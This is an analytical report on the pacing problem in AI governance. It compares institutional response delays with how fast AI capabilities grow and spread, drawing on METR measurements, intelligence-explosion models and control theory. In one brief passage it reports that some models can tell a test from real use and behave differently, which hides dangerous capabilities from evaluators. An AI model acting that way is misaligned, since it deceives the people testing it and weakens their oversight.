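# Whether institutions can respond in time to rapid change in AI capabilities

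## The question and the three delays

New artificial intelligence (AI) models can do things that models released only months earlier could not. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may find flaws in software it has never seen or hold a telephone conversation in a stranger's voice. Criminals can use some of these abilities, and others cause unintended damage. Legislatures, regulators, courts and AI companies can respond by banning a use, requiring a test or withdrawing a model, but these responses take time. People have long disagreed about whether institutions respond too slowly to new technology, and the different sides have often measured different things.

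### What "in time" means

A response is in time if it takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent or, failing that, before the harm becomes irreversible. The response time and the time to harm both start when the capability comes into existence. The response time ends when developers or users change what they do, and the time to harm ends when the harm occurs. How often models are released and how long a bill takes to pass through parliament matter only to the extent that they change either end point.

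The length of a delay doesn't by itself show whether a law came too late. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, recalls in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to the field. Calling that delay too long would require naming a harm that such a law would have prevented, and Marchant names none. A parliament can also pass a law very quickly and still be too late to prevent the damage.

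Institutions have longer to respond when they can undo the harm, as when a bank refunds stolen money months later. If a response depends on keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) private, it has to come before people download copies, because nobody can recall them afterward.

### Where the time goes

Response time has three parts. The information delay runs from the new capability to the moment when someone with authority knows of it. The decision delay runs from knowing to a binding decision, and the implementation delay from that decision to its effect on what developers or users do. Write *I*, *D* and *M* for these delays and *H* for the time from capability to harm. A response prevents the harm if

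*I* + *D* + *M* < *H*.

If people can still undo the harm for a while, the longer time until they no longer can takes the place of *H*.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific synthesis that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes conditions that lengthen all three delays. Developers keep much of what they learn in training and internal testing private, and their best internal models are more capable than the public ones. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. Once officials know about it, they may lack the technical staff to assess it, or hesitate to burden their own industry while rival countries do nothing. Repairing a model that hospitals and banks already use disrupts the services that depend on it.

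Suppose a company trains a model that can imitate any voice from a few seconds of recording, well enough to pass banks' telephone identity checks.

| Date | Event | Weeks since the capability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Training ends; nobody has tested the model for voice imitation | 0 |
| 1 February 2027 | The company releases the model | 4 |
| 8 March 2027 | A criminal group empties the first accounts | 9 |
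| 26 April 2027 | A bank reports the pattern to the banking regulator | 16 |
| 13 September 2027 | After collecting data and consulting the banks, the regulator orders them to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity | 36 |
| 10 January 2028 | The last bank switches to another check | 53 |

The information delay is 16 weeks, the decision delay 20 and the implementation delay 17. The harm began with the first thefts in week 9. The regulator issued its order 27 weeks after those thefts, and the order took full effect 44 weeks after them. Each delay is longer than nine weeks, so a government could have eliminated any two of them and still have acted too late to prevent the first thefts. Better fraud monitoring would have saved at most seven weeks, because there was no fraud to detect before 8 March. Only a test of the model or a forecast could have given an earlier warning.

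The order still protects everyone the criminals had not yet reached, and the banks can refund many of the others. The regulator is also only one of several bodies that could respond. The developer could perhaps have blocked voice imitation on its own servers within days of learning about the fraud, while a new statute might have taken years. Response time depends on which body acts and what measure it takes, so the claim that "institutions are too slow" is hard to assess without knowing which institutions are meant.

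### How others have divided the delay

Economists have long divided the delays in responding to recessions in a similar way. Their inside lag is the time a government or central bank takes to recognise a shock and decide what to do, so it covers the information and decision delays. Their outside lag is the time between the policy action and its effect on the economy, which roughly corresponds to the implementation delay. Some economists count the administrative work of starting a policy as part of the inside lag, but this report includes all of that work in the implementation delay.

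The division is useful because the two lags have different causes. A central bank watches the economy continuously and has few other duties, so its inside lag is usually shorter than that of a legislature, which has many other matters to consider. But deciding quickly does not shorten the outside lag. If an interest-rate change takes 20 months to work, the bank has to base its decision on what the economy will need 20 months later. The outside lag also varies, and the same measure may take 10 months on one occasion and 30 on another.

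Liu (2026) proposes a newer division into three lags in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which concerns robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. The observational lag is the time before the use of such machines and its effects on work become reliably visible. The institutional lag is the time before institutions start a substantive response to a verified signal, and the distributive lag is the time before support reaches the affected workers or regions. Liu counts a changed legal obligation, a formal review or a funded support scheme as ending a lag, but not public statements or preliminary consultations.

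The observational lag closely matches the information delay, but Liu adds that institutions can miss a change because of what they measure, as well as when they measure it. When robots take over transport inside a warehouse, the workers may go on picking and packing, and employment statistics will show the same people in the same jobs. Publishing these statistics more often would not help much, because they count jobs and the change is in the tasks. A regulator can also respond quickly to everything it sees but see only a small share of what companies deploy.

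The other two lags fit the three delays less well. Liu's institutional lag can end when an authority opens a review, before the decision delay is over. The distributive lag starts when wages or hours measurably change, so it overlaps with the observational and institutional lags, and adding the three together would not give a response time. Liu also proposes triggers, which are conditions set in advance that start a predetermined response. One would start a review when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% within a year and worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has validated them. Liu bases the whole argument on reasoning about institutions and does not measure how long any of the lags last.

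### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the general idea cultural lag. He contrasted material culture, such as machines, factories and raw materials, with the laws, customs and policies through which people adjust to it, and observed that the adjustment usually comes later. He tried to measure the lag, estimating that Americans went on felling their forests for at least a quarter of a century after the growth of population and industry had made conservation sensible. They were also slow to adopt compensation for injured workers, although Germany already had a scheme they could have copied in 1884. Some of the obstacles he listed were procedural, such as most US state legislatures meeting only every two years. In other cases one group felt the need for a change that the whole society had to make.

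Measuring such a lag requires a date when the law ought to have changed, and Ogburn himself found that date hard to fix. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a dissertation on his hypothesis, reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that it presented opinions about what should change as facts about timing. Measuring the time from a capability to a harm avoids part of this problem, since a theft or an accident has a date. But people can still disagree about what counts as a harm, and slow harms such as a loss of trust have no clear date.

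In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that faster lawmaking would not remove. While a technology is young and people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, and once the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, carmakers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

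If Collingridge is right, a long information delay also lengthens the decision and implementation delays, because it gives a technology time to become entrenched. Genus and Stirling report that his remedies included keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. These measures can give a government more time before a mistake becomes irreversible, though they don't make it respond faster.

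The term "pacing problem" became established through a 2011 book by Marchant and others that used it in the title. His chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes technology accelerating while legislation, regulation and the courts, if anything, slow down. This leaves some problems with obsolete rules and others with none. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) cites two further causes from Marchant, political inertia and the public's appetite for new technology.

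Collingridge's dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, although the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats it as in a sense the same problem restated. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what laws to pass about cars.

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not count. This is good evidence that a slow rule can miss its target, but it doesn't show how often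 harm comes before a response, because legislation is among the slowest responses available and the pace of capability gains is not the same as the time to harm.

*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) uses ChatGPT as its example of the pacing problem. ChatGPT spread through education, law and healthcare within months of its release in late 2022, ahead of the policies of the institutions that used it. But Italy's temporary ban over privacy, one of the reactions the paper lists, also came within months, and it relied on data-protection law older than ChatGPT. The episode can therefore also serve as evidence that some institutions act quickly when they already have the powers they need.

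### Three positions

One view is that no procedure that leaves room for evidence and consent can keep up with AI, so AI itself must slow down. The signatories of an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, drew a moderate version of this conclusion. They asked AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months so that developers and policymakers could build safeguards.

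Others argue that institutions can be fast enough if they prepare. Marchant favours soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts don't directly enforce. But he and a colleague found that about two-thirds of 634 such AI programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring they kept their promises. Chatham House argues for rules written in anticipation of change, and Liu argues for triggers.

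A third group thinks the lag is tolerable because AI spreads slowly, existing law already covers much of what people do with it, and waiting brings better evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI spreads slowly and so, in effect, that *H* is long. The argument for existing law goes back to the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote about the early internet in 1996 and argued that general legal principles suffice. Currie and colleagues reject this for AI, arguing that its opacity, autonomy and systemic risks call for AI-specific rules.

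## How fast AI capabilities change and spread

People who call institutions too slow for AI usually point to how fast the models improve, while people who find the lag tolerable point to how slowly people adopt them. Both can be right, because AI capabilities develop and spread in steps, each with its own speed. A developer's model gains an ability, the developer releases the model, and others then publish models with the same ability that anyone can copy. Meanwhile, firms build the ability into their work. The time to harm, *H*, depends on the step at which the harm begins.

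### What the models can do

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

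The doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can complete depends on where the series starts. In January METR (2026) put it at 89 days for models since 2024 and at about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's newest update and adds much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

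METR needed longer tasks because the models had nearly exhausted the old ones, and it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To measure a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the set could not show where its ability ended, and the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set held few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it.

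The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human task times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but changing all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. The check could not rule out that METR had used stronger human testers on harder tasks, which would change the trend itself.

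Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the best models moved through that easier range between early 2023 and the end of 2024. Some of the growth in those two years may be an artefact of the scale, but the growth since then can't be.

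Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The technology writer Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points go with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. This matches METR's trend partly because the conversion comes from METR's own sample of models. For hacking and other cyber tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about eight months in December 2025, before the 2026 models existed.

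Most of these tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI does at work. He calculates from Google's and OpenAI's published figures on their own researchers' tasks that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and he finds that the gap is growing.

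The same kind of data looks less flat at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. This means the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate doubled in under seven months, provided that researchers were still giving them similar work. Agents' performance on real work seems to trail their benchmark performance by a large factor while still improving. Which success rate matters depends on the user. An employer who wants to replace a team needs a high one, but 23% may be enough for a thief who can try a hundred times.

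### Release and copying

Most misuse can happen only once people outside the company can use the model, but an accident can happen earlier, during training or testing. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon were both out by late November. The time between releases is a poor measure of progress, because a company can split one advance across several releases.

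AI companies can also hide their progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had trained three more capable models by October 2026 without releasing any of them, and had finished the first in July. An official who learns of capabilities only from products on sale would have faced at least three more months of delay.

Next, a developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability, publishing the weights for anyone to download. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a gap of about a year. Until an open-weight model catches up, the companies whose models have the ability can still block dangerous uses on their own servers.

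In the voice-imitation example, if a downloadable model with the same ability followed the week 4 release by three months, it would appear in about week 17, long before the regulator's order in week 36. An order to the company would by then achieve little. The order to the banks would still work, because a bank that no longer accepts voices as proof of identity is protected whichever model produced the voice. An average lag is a poor guide to any particular ability, though, and open-weight developers may catch up sooner on popular tests than in other areas.

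### Use

Firms adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, 3.7% said yes in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in early August 2025. At that pace, the share doubles in a little under 17 months, and the length of task that AI can handle doubles about four times in the same period. The Bureau has since broadened the question, so later figures don't continue the series.

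Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that once a better model exists, someone still has to turn it into a product, workers have to learn when to trust it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign the factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use of it at work made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

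Their strongest argument is that caution slows adoption where mistakes are costly, so errors come to light while few people depend on the system. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If most risky uses go this way, *H* is long and evidence arrives during it, which would ease both Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem. The patchy results on judgement fit this argument, because a manager can't hand over a job without knowing in advance which parts will fail. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that serve its models.

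This argument seems mostly right for labour-market risks. Mass unemployment requires many employers to change how they work, so a government that starts to adjust training or benefits when a tenth of firms use AI may still have years to act. How fast the models improve matters here mainly because it may speed up adoption.

AI can enable theft, fraud and sabotage without being widely adopted. A gang that uses an imitated voice to empty bank accounts needs no regulator's approval, staff training or new office layout. Slow diffusion can even make such harms worse, because a criminal may take up a new model within days while a hospital runs old software that it patches once a quarter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society should place its defences downstream of the model, such as email filters and faster software patching, and that defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before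 attackers do. This advice is sensible, and it also works against the misuse of open-weight models. But it makes safety depend on how fast ordinary organisations adopt new defences, and the essay's main claim is that they adopt new technology slowly.

Adoption is also uneven, and is among the fastest in AI research. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

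### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build better AI, and the better AI helps more, institutions will have less time than past doubling times suggest. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to the podcast host Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

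Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The remaining evidence includes informal polls in which users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such ratings deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he inferred that each researcher's output had more than doubled. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the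 old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

Naam offers other explanations. He argues that Anthropic started behind the leaders and that catching up is easier than leading. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity at OpenAI doesn't establish faster scientific progress. A real acceleration at one company over one year seems likely, but it is much less clear whether it will last. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed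 several times as it received more data.

The episode also shows how long an information delay can be. Anthropic had committed to extra security and monitoring once AI enabled it to make two years' progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR published its findings on 5 November, about 13 months after the trend began to steepen. After reading them, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because nobody can recognise a change of trend from its first few points.

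How far could such a loop go? Many economic models describe it with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *A* is the AI's capability and *k* a constant. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the equation lets every improvement feed back at once. In reality developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the time once round this loop the generation time, *T*. The doubling time *D* mixes it with the size of the improvement:

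*D* = *T* / log<sub>2</sub>(*A*<sub>new</sub> / *A*<sub>old</sub>).

Take a generation time fixed at six months and suppose that each generation adds the square of the current capability, starting from 1.

| Months | Capability | Doubling time over the last generation, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 42 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 1,806 | 1.1 |

The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but growth never reaches infinity in a finite period, because only finitely many generations fit into that period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time falls but never goes below some minimum. The continuous version of the rule has no generation time, and it reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

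To get there in finite time, the generations must shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit. In a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Ord doubts that anyone can bring the time to design and train a system arbitrarily close to zero.

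This is only partly reassuring for a regulator. In the table, capability goes from 42 to 1,806 in a single step, and Ord warns that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the moderately dangerous ones. But the generation time does determine how many chances there are to examine a system before its successor exists. In this example, an institution that takes a year to respond would always be two generations behind, even if the doubling time were much longer.

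The time experiments take may limit how quickly one generation of AI follows another. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that made discoveries by testing hypotheses, nine in ten of which were useless. More intelligent agents picked useful hypotheses more often, but each test took the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. Required approvals narrowed the gap between agents. In software, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the hundred possible discoveries needed authorisation.

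Luuk assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so the floor is as much an assumption of the simulation as a result. An AI might design quicker tests or run thousands in parallel. The floor is also lowest in software, which makes up much of AI research, although large training runs still take weeks or months. The argument is stronger for the advances in medicine, materials or weapons that would come afterwards.

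"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, is about that later stage. Human research effort grows by only a few per cent a year, while the supply of AI labour grows far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that once AI can do most research, a century's worth of technological progress could plausibly happen in a decade, even without infinite growth. They ask the reader to imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in ten years. The six years between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb and the destruction of Hiroshima would then take about seven months.

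If Luuk is right about experiments, the compression would be stronger in mathematics and software than in fields where a trial has to wait for cells to grow or a patient to recover. Institutions could also use AI to draft and analyse faster, but elections, treaty negotiations and court cases would shorten much less because people have to take part in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some preparation has to happen before such a decade begins. An agency that takes five years to set up would miss half of the decade if its founders waited until then to start.

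## What control theory says about delayed correction

Comparing the response time with the time to harm, *H*, works for a response that happens once. But much of governing is repeated correction, in which an agency measures something, changes a rule, measures again and adjusts. A late correction can then make the next deviation larger, as well as miss the harm. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and industrial plants on course, gives exact limits on how much delay is tolerable in simple cases of repeated correction. The limits depend mainly on whether the thing being controlled stays put between corrections or grows by itself.

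### The feedback loop

Feedback is correction based on what one has already observed. Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2008) gives the steam engine governor as an early example. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls fly outward and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows and the balls come back together.

A feedback loop has four parts, and each has a counterpart among institutions.

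| Part | In a heated room | In AI governance | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The air in the room | Development and use of AI models | – |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Evaluators, incident reports, business surveys | Information delay |
| Controller | Thermostat | Legislature, regulator or a company's management | Decision delay |
| Actuator | Boiler | Inspectors, courts, engineers who change or withdraw a model | Implementation delay |

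In the simple processes below, stability doesn't depend on which part causes the delay. A month's delay in measurement reduces stability as much as a month's delay in enforcement, so *R* can stand for the total response time.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to companies, schools and states, where the people being controlled have their own goals. For example, a delivery company sets constraints and bonuses so that its drivers' own decisions lead to punctual deliveries.

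Åström and Murray warn that feedback can cause oscillations or even runaway behaviour in a system that had neither, and delay is one of the most common causes.

### A process that stays put

Suppose a visa office wants a backlog of 1,000 applications. At normal staffing it clears as many cases as arrive, so the backlog stays wherever it is, and for months it has been 1,100. The office now starts to clear extra cases every week, equal to 10% of the excess. If the backlog falls below 1,000, the office slows down by the same rule. Write *x* for the excess and *b* for the gain, which is how strongly the office reacts to a given deviation (here 0.1 per week). If counting the cases, deciding and moving staff takes *R* weeks in all, then

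*x*′(*t*) = −*b* *x*(*t* − *R*).

Without a delay, the excess shrinks smoothly by about a tenth a week. With a delay of 10 weeks, the backlog reaches 1,000 in week 10, but the office is still acting on a count of 1,100 and keeps clearing extra cases. The backlog falls to 950 in week 20 and rises to 1,024 in week 43. Each swing is about half as large as the one before, so the backlog eventually settles.

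With a delay of 20 weeks, the backlog doesn't settle. It falls to 850 in week 30 and rises to 1,208 in week 68, and each later swing is nearly 40% larger than the one before. The office would have done better not to try to clear the extra 100 cases.

Itkin (2026) proves in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* that the swings die out only if *bR* is less than π/2 (about 1.57). At that limit the information is a quarter of a cycle old, so the office's figures peak just as the real backlog passes its target. For a gain of 0.1 per week, the limit is 15.7 weeks. An office that reacts half as strongly can tolerate twice the delay, though it takes longer to clear the excess. This trade is always available if the process neither grows nor oscillates by itself. Middleton and Miller (2007) prove in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable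 Plants* that, for such a process and any given delay, some controller can cope.

### Economic policy that arrives late

Economists met the same problem when governments began trying to smooth the business cycle. In a 1953 essay on full-employment policy, Milton Friedman asked when such a government succeeds. Let σ<sub>X</sub> be the standard deviation of national income without the policy, σ<sub>Y</sub> that of the policy's effect on income, and *r* the correlation between the two. The variance of income with the policy is

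σ<sub>X</sub>² + σ<sub>Y</sub>² + 2*r*σ<sub>X</sub>σ<sub>Y</sub>.

This is smaller than σ<sub>X</sub>² only if *r* is below −σ<sub>Y</sub>/(2σ<sub>X</sub>). A policy whose effects are as large as the original fluctuations therefore needs a correlation below −0.5 to reduce the variance. If its effects come at random times, it adds to the fluctuations.

In a perfectly regular cycle, Friedman's condition means that a full-strength policy helps only if it takes effect less than a sixth of a cycle late, which is eight months in a four-year cycle. A policy half as strong can be about ten months late. Real business cycles are irregular, which makes timing harder. Friedman's argument explains when a policy would fail, but doesn't by itself show that any particular government's policy did.

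A. W. Phillips, an engineer turned economist, applied control theory to economic policy in papers published in 1954 and 1957. He distinguished between government policies that respond to the present shortfall in output (proportional control), the accumulated past shortfall (integral control) and the speed at which the shortfall is changing (derivative control). In his first model, proportional control alone left part of the shortfall in place. Integral control removed the rest but tended to set off cycles, which derivative control damped. His second paper showed that the outcome depended heavily on the length and shape of the lags, and that a policy that worked under one set of lags could produce growing fluctuations under another. A government would therefore have to measure its own delays before it could know how strongly to react.

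### When the regulated watch the regulator

Unlike a visa backlog, companies and criminals adapt to enforcement. Itkin simulated 240 agents who could behave loyally, moderately or radically. Radical behaviour benefited agents most unless the institution punished it. The institution punished more often when its alarm signal was high, but that signal measured how the agents had behaved some steps earlier.

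The simulation compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents chose at random with constant odds and ignored the alarm. Reactive agents took the opportunity whenever the alarm was low and had no memory of past punishment. Learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each action had turned out. Itkin ran every combination 50 times and recorded the share of runs that ended in what the paper calls runaway.

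| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" here means bounded oscillation. A run counted as runaway if radical agents made up more than 40% of the population at any moment in its second half. In these runs, their average share over that half never exceeded 30%. At a delay of 20 steps, raising the cut-off for radical agents' peak share from 30% to 50% lowered the runaway rate for reactive agents from 100% to 64%.

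With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16% to 64% as Itkin changed the institution's response from gradual to almost on-or-off. Itkin also tried a regulator that learned from experience but received the same delayed signal. The share of runaway runs fell from 32% to 20%, but this difference could be due to chance.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and some of the result follows from the design. Delay didn't destabilise the fixed agents because they ignored enforcement, which meant there was no feedback loop. The simulation's steps don't correspond to weeks or months, and nobody has checked which kind of agent AI companies resemble. Itkin also cites earlier models in which delay isn't destabilising. The simulation does make it plausible that if firms relax their precautions whenever enforcement seems slack, a regulator working from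 old reports will keep cracking down and easing off at the wrong times.

### A process that grows by itself

Reacting gently is good advice for a backlog, but it fails when the quantity multiplies unless someone holds it down. Take the number of computers infected by a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If the number grows at a rate *a* and the defenders remove infections in proportion to a count that is *R* old, then

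*x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *R*).

The gain *k* has to exceed *a*, or the defenders will remove fewer infections than the worm adds. If the delay is long enough, no gain is sufficient. Suppose *k* equals *a*, so that removal exactly cancels growth while the number of infections is constant. If the number then starts to rise at a small rate λ, the old count is too low by about λ*Rx*, and removal falls short by *a* times that amount. This shortfall adds to the growth. If *aR* is 1 or more, the added growth is at least as large as the rise that caused it, so the rise sustains itself. A larger *k* also magnifies the shortfall, and a very large *k* causes growing swings like the visa office's.

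The exact condition comes from looking for steady swings, *x* = *e*<sup>*iωt*</sup>, which mark the border between decay and growth. Substituting them gives *a* = *k* cos *ωR* and *ω* = *k* sin *ωR*, and together these give

*ωR* = *aR* tan *ωR*.

Between zero and a quarter turn, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle. The equation therefore has a solution in that range only if *aR* is below 1. In that case, the infections die out for any gain between *a* and *a*/cos *ωR*. If *aR* is 1 or more, no gain makes them die out.

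The doubling time is ln 2/*a*, so the longest tolerable delay is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times. The quantity also keeps growing until the first correction takes effect, by a factor of

2<sup>*R*/doubling time</sup>.

The table works this out for three doubling times within or close to the range of estimates for AI time horizons.

| Doubling time | Longest tolerable delay | Growth in six months | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
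|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 128 days (4.2 months) | 4.1 times | 17 times | 296 times |
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 10.1 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |

Nobody could operate close to these limits, because the range of workable gains shrinks to nothing as the delay approaches them. At half the longest workable delay, the gain can be anywhere between *a* and 2.5*a*. At nine-tenths of that delay, it has to lie between *a* and 1.17*a*, so whoever sets the gain must know the growth rate to within a few per cent. But the doubling times in the table differ by a factor of more than two.

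### How much prediction helps

The controller in the last equation reacts only to the size of the old reading. A better one could also use the trend to estimate where the quantity stands now. Middleton and Miller prove that for a process with one growing component, no controller with fixed linear rules can be safe against every delay up to a limit longer than 2/*a*. That is 2.9 doubling times, twice the limit for a controller that reacts to size alone. For a doubling time of four months, the limit rises from 5.8 months to 11.5. Their own controller, which also responds to the speed of change, can get arbitrarily close to this limit, but they warn that it is "not intended as a practical controller". Controllers whose rules change over time can, in theory, tolerate longer delays.

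Correcting for the accumulated error of the past doesn't have the same benefit. *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) finds that, for simple processes that grow on their own, adding this kind of correction, called integral control, does not increase the largest errors in strength or timing that a feedback loop can tolerate.

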